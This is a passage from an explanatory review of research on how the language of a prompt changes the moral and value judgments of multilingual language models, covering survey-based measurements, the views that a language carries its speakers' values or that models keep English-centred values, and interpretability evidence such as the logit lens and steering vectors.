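# How the Prompt Language Changes the Moral and Value Judgments of Multilingual Models

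## What changes when the language changes, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dozens of languages. The same model often gives a different moral verdict, or a different rating on a question about values, when a user asks the same question in another language. A growing body of research examines why the prompt language, meaning the language of the question, affects the answers, and whose values, if anyone's, the answers reflect when it changes.

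In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe a young man who has been dating a recovering addict for six months. She is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it judged the story in English but backed them when it judged a standard Chinese translation.

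Sometimes the explanation for a verdict refers to a specific culture. In another of their stories, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after medical debts cost them their apartment, to stop showering together. In English, the model's verdict was that she was at fault for restricting guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, the verdict was that she had done nothing wrong, because shared bathing can cause awkwardness "in Chinese family culture". The story doesn't mention China. Li and colleagues chose this second case because the verdict flipped and the moral considerations behind it changed a lot, so it illustrates a flip but doesn't show how common flips are. To measure that, they used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The share of stories whose verdict changed between the all-English and all-Chinese versions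 ranged across the 13 models from 15.6% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 36.5% (Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model).

### The basic experiment

Nearly all the research in this area builds on one design. Researchers prepare a set of questions in each language, put every version to the same model, and convert the replies into a form they can count. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) gave six models the same short moral stories in each language and used a program to extract an acceptability rating from 1 to 5 from every reply. It ran each story 10 to 20 times per model in each language, because at the usual settings a model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary between runs. With 15 stories and 20 runs, six models produce 1,800 ratings per language for a single condition.

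Changing only the language of a prompt is harder than it sounds, because experimenters also have to decide whether to translate the instructions and answer options. Many prompts also carry a country label, an explicit statement of the nationality the model should assume. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) separates the language from the country label: in its Chinese condition the whole prompt is in Chinese, and the line "You are a Chinese national" can be included or left out. Li and colleagues' Chinese condition separates them less clearly, because its prompt begins by describing the model as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". That is close to a country label, and it makes the remark about Chinese family culture less surprising. The language in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers can also differ from the prompt language, and Li and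 colleagues' full experiment varies the two separately.

### The instruments

The simplest test is a forced-choice dilemma. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one of two parties, such as a boy or an elderly man. The model must complete a sentence ending "it should save...". Every dilemma appears with its options in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position in a list regardless of which option is there. The human answers used for comparison come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered about 40 million such choices from around the world.

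Much of the work described below compares models' answers with human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of beliefs and values in many countries. In a typical item, people rate how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the latest completed wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and that the organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first. That wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. The next wave began in January 2024 and runs through 2026, so most comparisons use human answers that are several years older than the models.

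The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) has 36 statements. Respondents rate how well each one describes them from 1 to 5, and the averages give scores for six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.70 on care across English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 4.07 across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. To get the models to answer, Aksoy's instructions forbade them to explain themselves or to use words such as "cannot" and "unable".

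Because people rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 1 to 5, some researchers let the model write freely and score the text for the values in it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, split each written justification into sentences and looked the words up in a dictionary that gives every word a probability of signalling care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The dictionary was translated from English, which is a weakness in a study of language. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) had models write the moral of a story and asked people who had read the story in their native language to pick the better of two morals. Every moral was translated through another language before readers saw it, to reduce any advantage for morals that a model had written directly in the readers' language.

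Even a yes or no answer can be misread. In reply to "Do you not agree?", a Japanese *hai* ("yes") normally confirms that the speaker does not agree, while an English "yes" can mean agreement or disagreement. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages and read many of them twice, once by the opening word under a fixed rule and once by the whole sentence. The two readings differed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A researcher who counted only the opening words would have recorded many moral disagreements that the sentences do not contain.

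### Gap, distance and self-consistency

Studies often report that a model's values "depend on the language" or "align with" a culture, and these phrases can refer to three different measurements. The gap is how much the model's answers differ from one prompt language to another. The distance is how far its answers in a language are from those that the language's speakers give. Self-consistency is how often the model repeats its own answer when asked again in the same language.

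A large difference between a model's answers in two languages is very weak evidence of how far its answers are from those of human speakers. In a hypothetical survey, people rate from 1 to 10 whether divorce is justifiable, and speakers of language B average 4. Four models all answer 7 in English, 3 points from that average, and are then asked the same question in B.

| Invented model | Answer in English | Answer in B | Gap | Distance from B's speakers when asked in B |
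|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 7 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| S | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Q's answer shifts by six points between English and B, and P's does not shift at all, yet both end up the same distance from B's speakers. R and S have the same gap between their English and B answers, but S moves to the speakers' average and R moves away from it, so reporting only the gap would hide this difference. To support the claim that asking in B brings out B's values, the answer in B must be closer to B's speakers than the English answer is.

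Farid and colleagues found that the moral judgments of 13 models diverged substantially across six languages. They then compared the models' judgments with a native dataset, meaning questions and human judgments collected in each language rather than translated into it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi, so working in Hindi did not bring their judgments close to those of Hindi speakers.

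The size of the gap between languages depends on whether one compares individual judgments or totals. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 15.6% of Li and colleagues' Reddit stories between English and Chinese. But it ruled against the storyteller at similar rates overall, 42.7% in English and 44.8% in Chinese, because the flips went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Averaging over topics can also hide differences. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality across 16 languages and 14 topics, found no fixed lean for any language, since a difference between two languages on one topic narrowed or reversed on another.

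Huang and colleagues scored each story from 0 to 1 and found that the same model in two languages differed by 0.10 per story on average, while two different models in the same language differed by 0.15. On their stories, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language, though the difference between languages was not negligible.

Distance has its own complications. Jin and colleagues describe a model by six shares, such as how often it spares the young over the old or humans over pets, and do the same for people. The distance is the ordinary geometric one between the two lists,

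$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} (p_i^{\text{model}} - p_i^{\text{human}})^2},$$

which runs from 0 to $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. With the WVS, some researchers compare averages and others compare whole distributions, and the two can disagree badly. If half a population answers 1 and the other half answers 9, a model that always answers 5 has the average exactly right and resembles nobody.

The way researchers get answers from a model also affects the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions adapted from the WVS to four small open models, rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, and measured the average squared difference from national answers. Among the human populations he compared, the difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). A small Mistral model that reasoned before answering,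 with some randomness in its choice of words, came within 0.022 of the American answers, about as close as one Western country is to another. When the same model always chose the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, well above the difference between Germany and Iran.

Self-consistency therefore needs its own measurement. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, point out that survey-based tests of cultural alignment rest on an assumption of stability, meaning that the closeness they find is a property of the model and not of the test setup. If rewording the question within language B moves model S's answer anywhere between 2 and 8, both its perfect score of 4 and its gap of 3 are luck. Jin and colleagues checked stability for two models in 14 languages by writing five paraphrases of each prompt. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five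 led to the same choice. That is fairly stable, but on about a quarter of the dilemmas the wording alone split the answers three to two. Li and colleagues ran each story once per condition, always taking the most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness, but it cannot show how many of the flips would also have occurred if the story had only been reworded in English.

### How a model comes to have answers in many languages

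In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in billions of words of text. It picks up attitudes from this text along with grammar and facts, without anyone giving it moral rules. A multilingual model learns from text in several languages, and English usually has the largest share.

Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. Much of what models learn from English or Chinese text carries over to these languages, but Aksoy notes that models often perform worse in them, partly because many languages have to share one model's limited capacity. A model that is better at a language does not necessarily answer more like its speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models of differing language ability from two families, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's. In some languages, such as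 Portuguese, models with greater ability gave answers closer to those in the WVS, but in others there was no consistent pattern.

Preference tuning comes later. People, or models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project that collects such comparisons, researchers prepared 60 prompts and told a language model to write four short responses to each that differed along a dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. Picking a favourite among these responses expresses a view about values as well as style, so it matters who picks and in which language.

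### Three explanations

An early paper, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), asked whether multilingual models capture cultural differences or impose a Western view regardless of context. Both possibilities remain open, as does a third that claims less.

One explanation is that a model learns speakers' values along with their language, because the text it learns from also reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote it. Another is that the model has one set of values, learned mostly from English, and applies it in every language, but less consistently in some than in others. A third is that most of the differences have little to do with values and come from misunderstood questions, awkward translations and answers that would have varied even if the language had stayed the same.

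## The view that a language brings its speakers' values with it

When a model learns to predict text in pretraining, the language of a text helps because it is a clue to who the writer is, and what people write depends on who they are. A paragraph in Polish about divorce almost certainly comes from a Polish writer addressing Polish readers, so the best guess at its next sentence draws on what Poles tend to write about divorce. On this view, a question in Polish works a bit like a country label, because it suggests that the user is probably Polish even if the prompt doesn't say so.

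A short formula shows what the view needs. Let $q$ be the question, $\ell$ its language and $w$ a kind of writer who might be producing the answer. Then

$$p(\text{answer} \mid q, \ell) = \sum_w p(w \mid q, \ell)\; p(\text{answer} \mid q, \ell, w).$$

Changing the prompt language changes the model's inference about who the writer is. If writers in the two languages hold different views, the answer changes too. Preference tuning works against this, because it trains the model to answer as one helpful assistant whatever the language. If the tuning succeeded completely, the model would always identify the writer as the assistant, and the prompt language would no longer bring in other writers' views. The view that a language brings its speakers' values with it therefore assumes that some of the model's original sensitivity to language survives the tuning.

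This view also assumes that the text in a language comes mostly from one group of people. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) break this into two working assumptions, that a language can stand in for its dominant culture and that a culture leaves most of its written record in one language. They point out exceptions to both. People in both France and Senegal speak French, and some Egyptians post their opinions in English. Governments also write for foreigners. In a case study of Russian and Ukrainian state media, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts 246,984 articles from the Russian side, of which 215,984 are in English. A model could learn Moscow's account of events from these without training on any Russian text.

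### What the view predicts

If the view is right, prompting a model in a language should bring its answers closer to those of the language's speakers than prompting in English does, and should move them towards those speakers more than towards other people. The second prediction matters because answers can approach a population's by accident. Suppose a model answers 9 on a 10-point scale in English, but 6 in Arabic because it handles Arabic less well. If most national averages lie near the middle of the scale, the Arabic answer is closer to the Egyptian average, but also to the Korean and Brazilian ones, even though the shift has nothing to do with Egyptian values.

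A fair test therefore needs at least two populations and two languages.

### The Egyptian and American surveys

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran such a test, which gave the view much of its early credibility. They took 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 respondents from Egypt, and paired each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Each prompt described one of these people, including the region where they lived, and told the model to answer as that person would. They asked the model each question in four wordings, five times per wording, and used the most common of the five answers.

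The score compares the model's answer with what the real person said. On questions with ordered options, a near miss earns partial credit:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{number of options} - 1}.$$

An answer one step off on a four-point scale earns 0.67. The researchers dropped every question that the paired Egyptian and American answered the same way, so a model could not score well just by knowing what people everywhere think.

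They tested GPT-3.5 and three smaller models of equal size. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained mostly on English text, AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Egyptian survey: English → Arabic prompt | American survey: English → Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|
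| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 → 50.2 (+3.1) | 66.0 → 63.8 (−2.2) |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 → 49.5 (+3.3) | 54.6 → 51.1 (−3.4) |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 → 44.7 (−3.3) | 63.9 → 62.3 (−1.6) |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 → 46.7 (+1.5) | 53.2 → 57.8 (+4.6) |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT fit both predictions, since prompting in Arabic brought them closer to Egyptians and took them further from Americans. LLaMA-2 matched Egyptians worse in Arabic than in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of Arabic in its training, which is consistent with the mechanism, since a model can't reproduce norms that were absent from its training data. mT0 is harder to reconcile with this view. Arabic moved it slightly closer to Egyptians but three times as far towards Americans, and when only exact matches counted, it moved away from Egyptians.

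The comparison between LLaMA-2 and AceGPT comes closest to showing a cause. AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English. That training raised the match with Egyptians under Arabic prompts from 44.7 to 49.5, but it lowered the match with Americans under English prompts by more, from 63.9 to 54.6.

The effects of language are small compared with the differences between countries. Even when prompted in Arabic, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2 when it played Egyptians and 63.8 when it played Americans. Every prompt also named the person's region, such as Cairo, which already identifies the country, so the experiment can show only what Arabic adds to that information, not what effect it has alone.

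Later survey tests have had mixed results. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crossed four societies with four languages. Using local languages added variation to the answers, which fitted the real differences between societies better in two models but not in the other two. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a native-language prompt moved Claude further towards collectivist answers than an English prompt with the same country label, but moved Gemini in the opposite direction. If prompting in a language simply made models express its speakers' norms, one would expect both models to move in the same direction.

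### Russian, Ukrainian and the war

The view looks stronger on political questions, where writers in two languages can describe the same events in opposite terms. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a document from May 2019 in which Ukrainian campaign groups, think tanks and activists set out "red lines" for the newly inaugurated president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian asked the model for a political analysis in three stages.

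Both analyses got the basic facts right, including the date, the kind of people who had signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote. They judged the signatories differently. The Russian analysis called them a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", and described the document as a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" for an elected government. The Ukrainian analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and "watchdogs", and treated the document as ordinary democratic restraint on power.

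Smirnov connects the Russian wording to narratives in Russian state media, which portray Ukrainian activists as "grant-eaters" and foreign agents. The Ukrainian wording comes from Western liberal political science, and Smirnov does not treat it as neutral either. Most plausibly, in Smirnov's view, Russian-language text about Ukrainian civil society comes disproportionately from state media and aligned outlets, while much of the Ukrainian-language text comes from reform-minded media and the organisations themselves. But the politics of the people who rated answers during preference tuning may also have differed between the languages, and Smirnov had no access to the training data to check. The study had only one conversation per language, so some of the contrast could be chance. It also had no English version to show which analysis was further from the model's usual answer.

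Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had three recent models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. The balance score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a negative score means a lean towards Ukraine.

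The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with a balance of −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian. The gap is large and in the direction that the view predicts, but a model that had adopted the line of Russian state media would have scored above zero. The Russian balance is also close to the average across countries. Chupilkin assigned each of 197 countries and territories the average balance of its official languages, and the mean was −47.9. So most of the gap between the two languages comes from how strongly the models side with Ukraine in Ukrainian.

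Across 35 countries in a 2024 opinion survey, models were relatively more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries where more people viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57). But a weak grasp of some languages could produce part of this pattern. A model that understood none of the statements and rated them all the same would have a balance of zero, which on this measure looks like a shift towards Russia. The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Chupilkin points to Russia's military ties with that country, but poor comprehension would have the same effect. Poor comprehension is a much less likely explanation for the Mandarin balance of −42.7, because models read Mandarin well.

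### Changing the text

None of these comparisons can show that the training text causes the differences. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the text directly. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small open model trained on little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news with matching topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also shifted the answers in that direction, but less strongly.

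The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spilled over most into Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since what the model learned from text in one language appeared mainly in that language and in those that share characters with it.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, though nobody outside the companies can alter their training text. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, with both answers shown in the same language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time on questions about China's leaders and institutions, and about half the time on questions unrelated to China. With another model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the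 more capable GPT-4o. If the gap came from the models' poor Chinese, it should have been smaller in GPT-4o.

However, this evidence concerns the people and institutions that produce text, who may not represent the language's speakers. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese pages in a large open training collection matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. If a model's answers reflect its training text, prompting it in Chinese elicits the views that appear most often in Chinese text, which could be quite different from the answers Chinese households would give in a survey.

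In contrast, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models prompted in Chinese were highly negative towards political figures tagged "China (PRC)". The questions differ from those of Waight and colleagues, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but they don't both fit a rule that each language favours its home government.

### What bilingual people can and can't tell us

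Some bilingual people answer questions about values differently depending on the interview language, giving answers closer to those common among that language's speakers. One explanation is that a language brings to mind the norms of the places where a person learned and uses it. This explanation is similar to the account of language as context for models, and makes that account more plausible.

The better-known foreign-language effect has a different cause, though it can look like the same phenomenon. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine standing on a footbridge above a runaway trolley that will kill five people. The only way to save them is to push a heavy man onto the track. Among 725 Spanish and English speakers, 18% of those who read the story in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who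 read it in a foreign language.

Culture could in principle explain this. If Spanish-speaking societies put more weight on the common good, reading in Spanish might make anyone readier to sacrifice one person for five. Costa and colleagues tested this by including native speakers of Spanish and of English, and having some of each group read the dilemma in the other language.

| Share who would push the man | Story in English | Story in Spanish |
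|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Spanish made English speakers more willing to push the man and Spanish speakers less willing, so the norms associated with Spanish can't be the cause. The effect depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader. It was larger among people who rated their command of the foreign language below average (32 percentage points, against 20 for the rest).

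Random answers from confused readers don't explain it either. In a milder version of the dilemma, where people divert the trolley with a switch, 81% of those using their native language and 80% of those using a foreign one chose to sacrifice one person. Guessing would have pulled the second figure down towards 50%.

Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found weaker emotions in both versions of the dilemma, but judgments changed only in the footbridge version. The weaker emotions did not account for that change. They propose instead that using a foreign language reduces people's access to their knowledge of social and moral norms, which is nearly the opposite of the view that a language brings its speakers' norms with it.

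Neither finding applies directly to models. A bilingual person learned each language among particular people, and may also adjust to what an interviewer seems to expect. A model learns from text by millions of writers, including translations, and then goes through preference tuning, which has no close counterpart for bilingual people. People's answers shift with the interview language, which is a reason to test models for a similar shift but isn't evidence that they have one.

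The foreign-language effect applies even less well to models. Participants in the Spanish and English experiment began learning their foreign language at about 8 or 12 on average, long after their native one. A model usually learns all its languages in the same stage of training and by the same method, so none of them is native or foreign in that sense, and there is no reason to assume that it has an emotional reaction for a foreign language to dull. The nearest equivalent would be a language in which the model has read very little. If something like the human effect occurred there, it should shift the answers in the same direction in every such language, whatever the speakers believe. A model that became more willing to push the man in Swahili, Tamil and Welsh alike would fit that pattern, but it would not support the view that each language brings its own speakers' values.

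## The view that models keep English-centred values in every language

English usually has the largest share of a model's training text, so most of what a model learns about promises, divorce or theft comes from English. Instead of learning all of it again for Hindi, a model could more efficiently convert a Hindi question into the internal representations it already uses for English, work out the answer there, and convert the answer back into Hindi. If attitudes carry over with the concepts, a Hindi speaker gets answers that reflect the attitudes in English text.

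Early survey comparisons made this view plausible. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models with nationally representative surveys and found that the values of all five resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But a model's default values don't show whether its values change with the prompt language. Aksoy, who gave the MFQ-2 to models in eight languages, concluded that they do not impose English moral norms everywhere and that the influence of English varies by model.

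Taken literally, this mechanism would give every question its English answer, whatever the prompt language. Answers do differ between languages, so the view must also assume that converting into and out of the shared representations loses information, and loses more in languages with less training text. Answers in Hindi should then be less reliable copies of the English answers, and where they differ from English, they should not move towards what Hindi speakers think.

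### Reading the middle layers

Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from a technique called the logit lens. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position in the text, every layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

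The logit lens applies this final step early. A researcher takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ after some middle layer $\ell$, multiplies it by the same output matrix $W$, and looks up the most probable token:

$$\text{token}_\ell = \arg\max_t \; \text{softmax}(W h_\ell)_t.$$

The result is the word the model would produce if one skipped all the remaining layers.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the lens to four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not pass through English. The appearance of English words or English-like representations in the middle layers is called English routing.

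To measure this, they had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers. Mandarin gives the clearest results, because Dutch and English spell some words the same way, such as *water*, and routing through English can't be detected for those words. The share of Mandarin words that went through English was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four.

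An English word could appear in the middle layers without affecting the output, so Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. While the model generated text, they added steering vectors, which are differences between hidden states (for example, the state for "love" minus the state for "hate"). A vector built from English text generally worked better than one built from Dutch text for producing a Dutch sentence about animals.

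English seems to have this role because of the training data. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) had three smaller models translate single words. In Llama 3.1 8B, English dominated nearly every layer until the end. In a version of LLaMA 2 with heavy further training on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers even when the model was translating from English. Aya 23 8B activated several languages at once, including Japanese when translating English into Chinese, although English was still the strongest. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes Japanese as the usual internal language of LLM-jp, a model trained on Japanese and English text. A more accurate name for the view might therefore be "values centred on the main training language", which for most models is English.

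A model's size also affects how much it favours English internally. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages and compared, layer by layer, the probability of the answers in the prompt language with that of their English translations. In the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the English answers were more probable in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the answers in the prompt language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. When processing moved away from English, accuracy and agreement between languages usually fell, though less so in the larger models.

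This fits the second part of the view, since some of the inconsistency between languages seems to come from language-specific processing. It also suggests that English routing may be weaker in the largest commercial models. Outside researchers can't check this, because the lens requires access to a model's hidden states.

Lim and colleagues also found that steering the smaller models towards English improved their performance. The test questions covered reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, and had right answers that a model is more likely to give in English. On a question about values, the same steering would probably make a model's answers more consistent, but only by making them more like its English answers.

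### From English words to English speakers' values

None of these experiments tested values, so it is a large inference to conclude that a model's verdict reflects what English speakers think because its middle layers look English.

The experiments on facts show what the inference requires. Schut and colleagues asked models for capital cities in several languages and tested whether a hidden state splits into a fact and a language:

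$$h(\text{capital of Canada, asked in Dutch}) \approx h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}.$$

Blending the Dutch and English states changed the language of the answer but had little effect on its accuracy, as expected if the language and content parts are separate. The English-centred view holds for a moral question only if the verdict depends on the content part alone and that content carries the attitudes of people who write in English. The logit lens can't establish either condition. If a middle layer decodes to "divorce" during a Hindi conversation, we learn which word in the vocabulary is nearest to the hidden state, but not how the model will judge divorce. The English word may just be the nearest available label for a concept that the model learned from many languages.

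There is also evidence that representations derived from English can carry local culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the hidden states for prompts containing a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" with those for prompts that gave no cultural context. Adding the resulting English vector to prompts in another language made the answers more local, not more American. A vector averaged over other cultures also helped with a culture left out of the average, though less than stating the country did.

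A few experiments look at values directly. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of texts that differ on a value, such as a request for a breakfast tutorial and a request for a bomb tutorial. The researchers averaged the differences between the paired texts' hidden states to find a direction for each of seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in up to 16 languages. The directions for different languages were most alike in the middle layers. Directions from a model's dominant languages also tended to work in its other languages, more often than the reverse. Both results fit the English-centred view. However, in the 7B version of LLaMA 2, which is dominated by English, the English directions stood apart while those of the other languages resembled one another, which would be unexpected if the other languages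 simply borrowed the English concept. The researchers also machine-translated all the texts from English, so even the examples of fairness in other languages were originally English.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, come closer to a causal test. They extracted a direction for each of ten values, such as tradition and power, by averaging the hidden states of replies that expressed the value and subtracting the average for replies that didn't. Adding a direction extracted from English contexts also shifted how strongly models expressed that value on a questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

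This kind of transfer also happens from Chinese. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, used dilemmas written in Chinese to derive steering directions for 12 values, including harmony, rule of law and patriotism. The directions also worked in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. But before any steering, the models' support for these values varied with the prompt language. Mistral 7B, a mainly English-trained model, averaged 63.6 on the paper's support score in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. So a model can share a concept across languages and still give different answers in them. Mistral supported these values least in Chinese, which is odd if a language brings its speakers' values with it.

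These steering results show that models have concepts of values that work across languages, but they don't show whose priorities a model has. A researcher can use a direction for tradition to make a model express more traditional values in Korean. To learn whether the unsteered model is closer to Koreans or to Americans, the researcher still has to compare its ordinary answers with theirs.

A shared English-like state in a model's middle layers is also weak evidence of what determines its answer. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions such as whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone. When the text stated that the grandson was struggling, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish, but still chose the grandfather in Dutch. Across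 three models, information about stereotypes was easiest to read in the middle layers, but its estimated influence on the answer peaked at the final layer, 36–53% of the model's depth later. The researchers also switched off individual features, which are patterns of activity inside the model, and found that only 6–18% of those they tested had effects that held across languages.

Research on cultural knowledge also leaves open where the problem arises. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, found that models identify the relevant culture later, and with more confusion, when that culture is less represented. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which traces knowledge of mythology in 18 open models, instead places the failure at the output stage, where the model suppresses knowledge it contains. Both could happen in the same model. If this suppression also happens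 with values, a model could represent a local norm but fail to express it for reasons other than English-like middle layers.

### Moral judgments in six languages

The most detailed behavioural evidence for the view comes from Farid and colleagues, who tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They took moral questions from two datasets with human judgments from English speakers, one with judgments from Chinese speakers, and the native dataset, UniMoral, which covers all six languages.

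Models agreed best with the English speakers' judgments when prompted in English, as all three explanations would predict. The Chinese dataset should be more informative, because a model that takes on Chinese speakers' values should do best on it in Chinese. The models did not, but their average scores were only around 0.5 even in the best languages. Guessing would do about as well on these yes-or-no questions, so the comparison provides very little evidence about values.

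On the native dataset, average scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain this ranking, which Farid and colleagues take as evidence that models do not adapt to the moral norms of each language's speakers.

But 0.32 is suspiciously low. Each item asks for a choice between two actions, so a coin flip would score about 0.5. The metric is weighted F1. For each option, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it picks the option) with recall (how many of the cases where people chose the option it finds):

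$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The final score averages the F1 scores for the two options, weighted by how often people chose each. If people split evenly and a model always picks the first option, its precision on that option is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. F1 on the other option is 0, so the final score is 0.33. The average score for Hindi is almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

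English-centred values are a poor explanation for a score like that. To get it, a model with American views would have to disagree with Hindi speakers on most of the dilemmas, far more often than if it answered at random. The scores of individual models also point to a different problem.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
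| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

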